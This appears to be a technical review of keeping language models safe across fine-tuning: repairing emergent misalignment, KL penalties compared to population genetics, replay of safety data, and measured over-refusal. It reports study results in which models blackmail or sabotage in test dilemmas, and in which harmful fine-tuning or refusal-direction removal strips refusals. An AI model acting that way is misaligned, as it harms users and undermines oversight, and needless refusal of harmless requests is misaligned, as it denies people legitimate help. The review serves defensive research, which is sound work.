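Wang and colleagues repaired the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, which they count as 120 examples, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%. When they used correct health advice instead, the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5%. One test question asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, which health advice doesn't cover, so the repair must have worked through something that the behaviours share.

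On a broader set of tests, however, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on unrelated data seems to have switched off the general misalignment without undoing everything the model had learned.

Rao and colleagues give a reason to doubt very fast repairs. They trained their model alternately on bad and good answers to 6,000 financial questions. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 good examples, and another round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Differences in form could affect other repair experiments too, so 120 examples is not a reliable estimate of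 how many repair generally needs.

### How far good training spreads

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow dataset, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. They trained it in several ways:

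| Training data | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

*Results from* Kutasov and colleagues*.*

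The advice data worked about as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test, even though the dilemmas in it were faced by the user rather than the model. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

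In terms of the information budget, the test-like examples seem to have repaired many items separately, while the advice changed something that affects all of them. The effects of training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also generalised widely, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, gains from constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. But that training targeted harmlessness, so this result is weak evidence that the gains would survive fine-tuning on something unrelated.

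Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. The effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and the choice of documents made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

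These findings are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the effects of their most obvious approach did not spread. They developed their best dataset through many rounds of trial and error, so its effects probably spread further than those of ordinary alignment data would.

Fixes that generalise within one type of failure are easier to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best fixes also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that instances of deception have something in common, but not that deception and sycophancy do.

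### Independent and shared storage compared

Suppose a model has 1,000 safe behaviours and each has a 1% chance of breaking at every update. The table compares three ways of storing them. Its last column shows the average information needed to identify what broke, calculated using the binary entropy h(u).

| How the model stores 1,000 behaviours | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance that nothing breaks | Bits needed per update |
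|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | 81 |
| Behind ten switches, each controlling 100 | 10 | 31 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Behind one switch | 10 | 99 | 99% | 0.08 |

If the behaviours were stored separately, an update would almost always break fewer than 20 of them. Without repair, half would be gone after 69 updates, and regular tests would reveal the decline long before then. If one switch controlled them all, there would be a 50% chance that every behaviour was lost after 69 updates, and otherwise all would be intact.

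Repairing a single switch would take a thousandth of the information needed to repair a thousand separate ones, and a developer could tell whether it had broken by testing any one of the behaviours it controls. The number of training examples needed would fall by less, because each training step changes the weights only slightly. A developer might need a hundred examples to convey one bit of information.

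Behaviours do not have to share a switch completely for the risk to change. If the correlation between any two of n behaviours breaking is ρ, the standard deviation of the number broken is

√(nu(1 − u)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

For the 1,000 behaviours, a correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 3 to 32, about the same as storage behind ten switches.

Measurements of refusal suggest that it has a shared core and parts specific to each category. Suppose that at each update the core has a 0.5% chance of failing, which would break all 1,000 behaviours, and each behaviour also has its own 0.5% chance of breaking. The expected loss is still about ten behaviours, and identifying which ones broke takes about 45 bits on average. But all 1,000 would fail together in one update out of 200, while in the other 199 the developer would see only about five broken behaviours and could easily conclude that erosion was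 slow and manageable.

Measurements inside the model might give some warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

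## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

A developer who cannot tell in advance which behaviours an update will break can still limit how far the update moves the model. The usual method is a KL penalty, a training term that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before the training began. The resulting equation closely matches one from population genetics and explains why the same penalty can protect alignment in one setting and hinder it in another.

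### The penalised objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π‖π₀),

where D is the KL divergence in nats and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

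where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β ln Z − β D(π‖π*),

a form that Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) use in *Retaining by Doing*. The first term does not depend on π and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The solution multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and refusing earns 1 point more than complying. With β = 0.25, the odds of refusing rise from 1:4 to about 14:1, so the trained model refuses 93% of the time. With β = 1, it refuses only 40% of the time.

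### Free fitness

The genetic counterpart assumes that mutation is rare enough for a population to carry just one genotype most of the time. Occasionally a mutant spreads to everyone and replaces it. If allele *A* has an advantage of s over *a*, and mutation is equally common in both directions, *A* replaces *a* exp(2Ns) times as readily as *a* replaces *A* in the standard haploid model. Over a long period, the population therefore spends exp(2Ns) times as long with *A*. For whole genotypes, the rule becomes

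ψ(g) = φ(g) exp(2N ln w(g)) / Z,

where w(g) is the fitness of genotype g, ψ(g) is the share of time the population spends with it, and φ(g) is what that share would be without selection. Yoh Iwasa published a general version of this theory in 1988, and Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh derived the rare-mutation case in 2005.

This is the same equation as the solution for π*. The neutral distribution φ takes the place of the reference model, log fitness takes the place of reward, and 2N takes the place of 1/β. The quantity that ψ maximises, called free fitness, also has the same form as the training objective:

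average of ln w − D(ψ‖φ)/2N.

The name comes from free energy in physics, where temperature plays the role that 1/2N does here. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, the formula requires that, at equilibrium, every change be as common as its reverse. That condition generally fails when migration or recombination is about as strong as selection, or when a genotype's fitness depends on how common it is.

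A strong penalty thus acts like a small population. Selection hardly affects a site where Ns is well below 1, and training hardly affects a preference whose reward is well below β. If the reference model chooses between two answers equally often, a reward difference of β/10 raises the better answer's share only to 52.5%, however long training continues. The analogy holds only for results about equilibrium. It does not extend to Muller's ratchet or mutational meltdown, because a KL penalty involves no lineages that can die out.

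### The two roles of the reference model

Mutation and drift set the neutral distribution, but a developer can choose any model as the reference. That choice determines whether the penalty helps or hurts alignment.

During alignment training, the reference is the pre-trained model or a lightly trained version of it. The reward favours safe answers, and the penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, as mutation and drift do in a population. During later fine-tuning, the reference can be the aligned model. The reward then comes from the new task, and the penalty pulls the model back towards safe behaviour.

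To see the difference, suppose alignment training starts from the model that refuses 20% of the time. Then take the version that refuses 93% of the time as the reference for a new task that gives complying an extra half point:

| Penalty strength β | Refusals after alignment training (reference refuses 20%) | Refusals after the new task (reference refuses 93%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93% | 65% |
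| 0.5 | 65% | 83% |
| 1 | 40% | 89% |

*Calculated from the formula for π\*.*

A stronger penalty reduces refusals in the first case and preserves them in the second. In the second case, the penalty acts more like migration from an unmutated population than like selection, because the reference supplies undamaged behaviour. The protection is only partial, since for any finite β training still removes some refusals to increase reward.

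### Does KL distance predict forgetting?

If distance from the reference causes forgetting, a model that learns a task while moving less should forget less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting in the language models with six standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning made them worse as it improved performance on the new task.

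The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so something else must have kept these models close to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. The nearest distribution that is always correct keeps the model's correct answers in their existing proportions, and its divergence from the original is −ln p, or 0.69 nats when p = 50%. On-policy training finds this distribution under simplifying assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet. Supervised training instead copies a teacher's wording, which may be much further from the original without being any more correct.

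They then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting, using a small network that they could train hundreds of times. The network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and they measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. The best predictor was D(π₀‖π), measured on the new task, which compares the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The usual order explained 93%, while measures of change in weights or activations explained between 34% and 58%. When the researchers chose training labels to minimise the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

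Chen and colleagues found similar results for reinforcement learning but a much weaker link with KL distance. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. In Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training lowered average scores on other tasks by 28 to 39 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered them by at most about 8 points. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

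Across Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation between KL distance and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. Some individual results do not fit the proposed law. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions moved it by only 3 nats but lowered its performance on other tasks by 14 points. The same method moved Llama-3.2-1B by 52 nats when it learned instruction following, but lowered its performance by 7 points. These figures pool different tasks and models, and the researchers estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so they are a weaker test of the law than a comparison within one task.

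Other work also finds that distance alone does not predict how much a model forgets. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more old ability than supervised training despite a larger KL divergence. They measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one and began reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so this is not a strict failure to replicate *RL's Razor*. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which used a different measure of distance between distributions, reports two training runs that moved a model by almost identical amounts, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one retained 83% of its old performance and the other 95%.

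One possible reason is that some changes do more damage than others of the same size. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the training data. Excluding those tokens from training nearly eliminated forgetting in its tests. This would also fit the harm that one-word answers did to models that usually wrote at length.

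Reinforcement learning does not always cause less forgetting. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, it began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can lose the ability to solve some of the problems they are training on. The share of maths problems that a model could solve within 32 attempts fell during training.

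Supervised training can also do well when the teacher resembles the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that demonstrations from a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The smaller Qwen3 model also outperformed the reinforcement learning models on a difficult science test. The practical advantage therefore seems to come from training on answers close to what the model would already write. Chen and colleagues got most of the benefit with supervised training by having the model write new training answers at the start of each pass.

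### Direct tests on safety

Most of these experiments measured general abilities. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety tests but averaged the results with those for other tasks. Cho and colleagues base their theory of the small safety losses after reinforcement learning on the KL-penalised solution, but they set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the solution multiplies the odds of being correct by at least e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restricts where training ends up.

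Their worst-case guarantee is correspondingly loose. If a model is right 80% of the time on some prompt and training makes it right every time, the guarantee allows the share of safe answers to change by up to 50 percentage points. The small losses they observed are more likely due to on-policy training, early stopping, or the weak connection between correct maths and safety.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the penalty itself, with the aligned model as reference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers and then asked it general questions:

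| Training data | Misaligned answers, no penalty | Misaligned answers, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% |

*Results from* Kaczér and colleagues*, one run each.*

The penalty removed about 90% of the broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning some harmless tasks. One task was arithmetic in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary training raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, while training with the penalty left it at 0 to 1%. The penalty slightly improved the model's answers to questions in Faroese, however, so it does not block learning on every unfamiliar task. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which misalignment returned after a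 small amount of training without the penalty, so a developer may have to keep applying the penalty in every later update.

The penalty did much worse when harmful requests were part of the training data. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles, but replaced one in ten training examples with a harmful request and a compliant answer. The attack success rate on a standard set of requests rose from 7% to 95%. With a KL penalty on every token, it still rose to 73%.

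Wang and colleagues then identified 50 tokens, such as "cannot", that the aligned model uses much more often than its pre-trained version when responding to harmful requests. Penalising changes only to those tokens gave a rate of 69%, and giving the most important ones extra weight reduced it to 51.5%. The largest improvement came from changing the reference model's input. A reference model protects safe behaviour only in contexts where it still behaves safely. During training, it calculates each token's probability from the harmful request and the compliant answer so far, and in that context it also becomes more likely to continue complying. When Wang and colleagues mixed in the predictions it makes without the request, the rate fell to 10.5%, and accuracy on the news task hardly changed.

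### Rare prompts

An average over prompts can hide a large change in a small number of them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is safety-critical, and the reference model complies with such requests only once in 22,000 attempts. If training makes the model comply every time, the divergence on those prompts is ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. This adds only

10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 nats

to the average. With β = 0.05, the value that Chen and colleagues used, the penalty for losing all these refusals is 0.00005 points of reward. One more correct answer in every 20,000 would be enough to compensate for it.

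Rarity matters because all prompts share the same weights. A change that improves common answers may also weaken a refusal to a rare prompt, and this adds almost nothing to the average penalty. If a model could adjust its answers to each prompt separately, rarity would not matter. The solution π* applies to every prompt, so a refusal that earned no less reward than complying would stay at least as common as in the reference, however rare the prompt.

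Training may not include the prompts where the problem would appear. A run with 5,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 61% chance of including none of the safety-critical ones, and a dataset of maths problems probably contains none. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds a related difficulty in a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one. In theory, training towards a KL-penalised target that includes the old behaviour preserves it, but once the model rarely produces that behaviour, small batches of its own answers may contain no examples of it to learn from.

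The same dilution occurs within answers. If one token in a 200-token reply determines whether the model refuses, a shift of 10 nats at that token raises the average per token by only 0.05 nats. This is one reason to weight safety tokens more heavily, as Wang and colleagues did.

Developers can also change which prompts the average covers. If they calculate the penalty on a separate set in which one prompt in ten is safety-critical, the same loss of refusals adds 1 nat instead of 0.001. This requires storing safety prompts, so it is a form of replay. The penalty also protects only the kinds of request included in the set.

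### Fixed and moving references

A developer must also decide whether to keep the original aligned model as the reference or replace it with the latest version after each update. SafeAnchor, for instance, applies a small penalty for moving away from the previous model. A moving reference lets the model build on what it has learned, but each permitted change starts where the last one ended, so small changes can add up to a large departure from the original model.

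A simple geometric model gives the total. Represent each version of the model by a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with the same spread σ in every direction. If an update moves the centre by a distance d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). Call this ε. When successive updates move in random directions, the squared distances add up on average, so after n updates the expected divergence from the original is

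nε.

When every update moves in the same direction, the distances themselves add up to nd, and the divergence is

(nd)²/(2σ²) = n²ε.

For intermediate cases, let c be the average cosine similarity between the directions of different updates. The total is then ε[n + n(n − 1)c]. Even a slight tendency to move in one direction eventually dominates:

| Updates | Fixed reference, total limited to 0.01 | Moving reference, random directions | Moving reference, c = 0.1 | Moving reference, same direction |
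|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 100 |

*Divergence from the original model in nats when each update moves the model by 0.01 nats.*

If two models diverge by D nats on a prompt, their probabilities of refusing it differ by at most √(D/2). An update of 0.01 nats can therefore change the refusal probability by at most 7 percentage points. After 20 such updates, the limit is about 32 points if they go in random directions, but if they all go in the same direction, it no longer rules out a complete loss of refusals.

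The information that selection adds to a population cannot grow this fast. Hledík and colleagues proved that the total is at most the sum of the contributions from each generation, which would be nε here. The two cases differ because genetic drift keeps spreading out the neutral distribution, making a given change less improbable over time, while a stored model does not spread out.

Real updates probably fall between the random and fully consistent cases. Training on harmless Dolly examples moved Qwen3-8B's weights steadily in one harmful direction, and elasticity would also make different tasks move a model in the same direction. But the KL penalty experiments described here each cover a single update, so they do not measure c.

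The solution π* shows the effect of a moving reference more directly. If each new solution becomes the next reference, the rewards add up in the exponent:

πₙ(y) = π₀(y) exp([r₁(y) + … + rₙ(y)]/β) / Z.

When every task has the same reward, resetting the reference to the latest model after each of n updates has the same effect as keeping the original reference and dividing β by n. In genetic terms, the population becomes n times as large. Suppose the aligned model refuses 93% of the time, β is 1, and each new task makes complying worth 0.1 points more than refusing. With a moving reference, refusals fall to 64% after 20 updates and 8% after 50. With a fixed reference and a reward only for the latest task, they stay above 92%.

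That comparison makes the fixed reference look better than it is, because its solution contains nothing from the earlier tasks. If the developer keeps rewarding all the tasks so that the model retains them, the rewards add up as they do with a moving reference, and the result is exactly the same. The fixed reference offers more protection only if the developer also strengthens the penalty, which limits how much the model can learn in total.

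A developer could avoid much of this conflict by using different references for different prompts. The original aligned model could remain the reference for requests that the fine-tuned model should still refuse, and a recent model could be the reference for everything else. The developer would need to revise the fixed part whenever its policy changed, since that part would otherwise preserve the original model's mistakes along with its refusals.

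## Replay of earlier safety data

Replay means mixing examples from earlier training into later training. A developer who calculates a KL penalty on stored safety prompts is already using it. In the usual version, the developer saves some prompts with safe answers before the first update and adds them to every new dataset, so most gradient steps include one or two stored examples. If a weight change helps the new task but makes the stored answers less likely, the error on those answers rises, and training partly reverses the change.

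Replay corresponds to migration in genetics. Suppose a share m of a population arrives each generation from a place where everyone carries the working allele, while mutation breaks working copies at rate μ. Even without selection, the working allele settles at a frequency of about m/(m + μ), which has the same form as r/(r + u) in the two-rate balance. Migrants can also bring back an allele that has disappeared, just as replay can restore an answer the model has stopped giving.

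If a share c of the source population carries the working allele, its frequency in the receiving population settles near mc/(m + μ), where m is the migration rate and μ is the mutation rate. This is never above c. Whether replay has such a limit depends on where the replayed behaviour comes from.

### Stored answers and stored scores

A developer can train on the text of the stored answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model whatever the author of the answers wrote. Another option is logit distillation, which preserves what the original model would have done. Before predicting a token, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The developer records the original model's logits on the stored examples and penalises the new model for departing from them.

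Replaying earlier safety data is nearly equivalent to adding a KL penalty towards the original model if that model wrote the answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on text sampled from a model has the same gradient, on average, as a KL penalty towards that model, but with more noise.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three models of about 4 billion weights each on new facts. Without replay, scores on five general tests fell by 28.1 points on average. Replaying the model's own answers to general instructions cut the loss to 3.1 points when they trained it on the text of the answers, and to 2.4 when they trained it to match the original model's full predictions. With answers from another source to the same instructions, the loss was 7.5 points, so the source of the answers mattered more than the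 training method.

Neither team tested safety. Here a developer may have good reason to prefer answers from a source other than the original model, because that model might comply with harmful requests and copying its answers would preserve that behavior.

### Three tasks in six orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado compared both kinds of replay over a sequence of updates. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Python code, German-language summaries and science questions, using 5,000 examples of each. They measured attack success on 240 harmful requests.

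Without replay, Mistral's attack success rate climbed from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% over all six orders, while Llama's went from 5.8% to 33.5%. The order of the tasks made a large difference:

| Order of tasks | Mistral, after each task | Llama, after each task |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 |
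| Code, science, summaries | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 |

*Attack success rates in percent without replay, from* Ruellan and Benavides-Prado*.*

Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks. Under constant proportional loss, order would not matter, and no task could lower the rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the final rate had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points across three random seeds of the first order. Training on science questions removed 5% of Llama's safe responses when they came first, but 19% and 31% when they came last.

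Training on code seems to pull the rate towards a certain level. Llama's rate ranged from 5.8% to 38.8% before code training and from 19.6% to 30.4% afterwards. Three rounds of code training on smaller datasets took it to about 29%. Training on summaries had a similar effect, while science questions raised the rate every time on both models. Some tasks can therefore either weaken refusals or restore them, depending on the starting rate, even when the developer does nothing to maintain them. The cause is unknown, and other models and tasks may behave differently. In SafeAnchor, for instance, task order hardly mattered.

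### What each kind of replay preserves

For replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 500 examples from a public safety dataset: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They kept only requests that the original model had handled properly. All 500 went into every task's training data and made up about 9% of it. That share understates their influence, because training weighted the average error on the stored answers in a batch equally with the average error on the new ones.

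A control run used the same batches and the same number of gradient steps as replay but ignored the stored examples. The researchers compared all the methods on three of the six orders. They measured over-refusal with two tests, XSTest and the much harder OR-Bench-hard:

| Model and method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
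| Control without replay | 71.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Control without replay | 41.7 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Stored answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

*Percentages after three tasks, from* Ruellan and Benavides-Prado*.*

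Replaying stored answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance on Mistral, but the model then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior. Llama's attack success rate therefore stayed low, but it continued to over-refuse, since the original model already refused 72.4% of those harmless requests. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

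Mistral's 46.7% is slightly better than the original model's 52.1%, although simple migration from the original could not improve on the original's score. This is probably because the stored set contained only requests that the original had handled well, which made the set a better source than the original model as a whole.

With both methods, attack success was low in all six orders, averaging 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama. The models learned the new tasks about as well as without replay. Mistral's code score, for instance, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. A developer who checked only harmful requests and task scores would have missed the rise in over-refusal.

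Gemma-2-9B's safety degraded much less. Its average attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 8.5% without replay and stayed at 2.1% with either method. The researchers also tried Safe LoRA, which needs no stored examples, at the same setting on Llama and Mistral. It cut attack success on Llama from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. It did not help on Mistral.

### Refusal can survive without its original direction

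Comparing the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues before and after training is one way to check whether replay preserves the original mechanism or builds another. On Mistral, the direction after distillation had a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original. After training on stored answers, the similarity was 0.718, slightly lower than the 0.737 after unprotected fine-tuning. Yet the model trained on stored answers was by far the safest of the three. The change in the refusal direction is therefore a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost.

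Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then calculated each fine-tuned model's own refusal direction and removed it. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after training on stored answers. The replayed answers seem to have taught Llama to refuse by some other route, which fits the idea that replay brings in new material instead of protecting what was there. But the test used one layer and 60 requests, so the refusals may depend on a direction that the researchers did not extract.

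### Fitting the two rates to Llama

The control and distillation runs allow a rough fit of the two-rate balance. Count every response that the test did not mark as harmful as intact. In the control, the intact share fell from 94.2% to 58.3% over three tasks of 1,032 gradient steps each, or 3,096 in total. The erosion rate per step is therefore

u = 1 − (58.3/94.2)^(1/3096) ≈ 0.00015.

With distillation, 95.1% of responses were intact at the end. If that is the equilibrium, then r/(r + u) = 0.951, and

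r = u × 95.1/4.9 ≈ 0.003.

At these rates, any distance from equilibrium halves about every 220 steps, so the model would almost reach equilibrium within the first task.

The same calculation fails if one update means a whole task. The control then gives u = 0.15, and the equilibrium formula requires r = 2.9, which means upkeep would have to repair almost three times as many behaviours as were broken. Even perfect repair, with r = 1, would keep only 87% intact. The formula fails because it assumes that upkeep repairs only behaviours already broken when the task began, whereas replay works throughout the task. If repair came at the end of each task and covered the new damage too, r would be 0.74. A value of r is therefore meaningful only for a stated length of update.

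The fit also uses one u for all three tasks, although the code task sometimes reduced attack success. More seriously, Llama began at 94.2% and ended at 95.1%, so the data do not establish whether distillation repaired damage or prevented it. A developer could test this by starting distillation from the damaged control model. If the fitted rates are right, that model's attack success rate should fall from 41.7% to below 10% within about 660 steps.

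Mistral's results show another problem with the two-rate balance. The control run gives almost the same u as Llama's, 0.00016, but fitting the distillation result gives an r of only about 0.0002, roughly a fifteenth of Llama's. Repair is unlikely to have been so much weaker, because the stored examples came from the same dataset and the training was the same. The two-rate balance assumes that upkeep pulls a model towards perfect safety, but distillation pulled Mistral towards a model that complied with half of all harmful requests.

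Replaying stored answers does train toward perfect safety, and the values of r for the two models are closer in this case, at around 0.013 for Llama and 0.016 for Mistral. Each value depends on only two or three harmful responses out of 240, though, so the agreement could be due to chance.

### Is over-refusal a form of load?

Over-refusal behaves like a side effect of upkeep rather than like Haldane's load, which does not depend on the strength of selection. Unprotected fine-tuning reduced over-refusal from 72.4% to 8.3% on Llama, because the updates that removed justified refusals also removed mistaken ones. Over-refusal rose again with upkeep, and it rose most with the method that reduced attack success the most.

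In other studies, safety data also made models refuse more harmless requests. *Unforgotten Safety* fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Distillation on stored safety examples reduced attack success from 76.7% to 2.3% but raised over-refusal from 1.3% to 14.4%. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data mixed into maths training on three models and found that the mixtures that made models safer generally also made them refuse more harmless requests.

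Over-refusal depends heavily on what the developer replays. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on Mistral, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders they tested, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on safety training for a small Portuguese model, reports that over-refusal nearly doubled when new refusal examples reduced general data from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%. On Llama, distillation prevented nearly all of the safety loss and left over-refusal within three points of the original model's. So maintaining safety need not make a model more cautious, but it will preserve any excess caution the original had.

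Correcting the original model's mistakes before replaying its answers can keep the fine-tuned model from inheriting them. In *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), models wrote their own safety prompts and answers, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for five ordinary tasks. Llama-3 gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time after fine-tuning without replay, and 5.9% of the time when its own unedited answers were replayed. Leaving out its unsafe answers reduced this to 5.0%, while replacing them with safe ones reduced it to 0.6%. The corrected cases were also over-represented in the training data, which probably contributed to the larger reduction.

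Replaying outside data can be worse than replaying none. When Fang and colleagues replayed BeaverTails, a public dataset, Llama-3's rate of harmful answers rose to 31.6%.

### How much replay is enough

Replay can work with little safety data. The main runs in *Unforgotten Safety* stored 250 safety examples for 5,000 training examples, or 5%. Cutting the store to 150 left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 2.4%, and cutting it to 50 raised the rate only to 3.5%. If these rates are equilibria, storing five times as many examples raised r by only about half, possibly because a larger store adds variety without making replay more frequent.

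A larger share of safety data sometimes makes a model less safe. After maths training with 10% self-generated safety data, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 0.9% of the requests in one difficult test, compared with 8.1% after training with 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. *DataRx* also found cases where more safety data increased attack success, possibly because the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk that the examples covered. The two-rate balance cannot represent this effect, because in it more repair is always better.

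Small shares also work for general knowledge. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with up to 1.3 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. Mixing in 1% of pre-training data prevented most of the forgetting. Apart from a small constant, the increase in error on the pre-training data followed

A × D^β / [(1 + Bp)N]^α,

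where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, p is the share of replayed data, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. In the fit for scientific papers, 1% replay cuts this increase to about a quarter.

Replay can also help a model learn the new data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that small models using replay learned as much from scarce new data as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much data without replay. In models with 8 billion weights, replay improved web navigation by 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. The benefit was largest when pre-training had included little of the new material.

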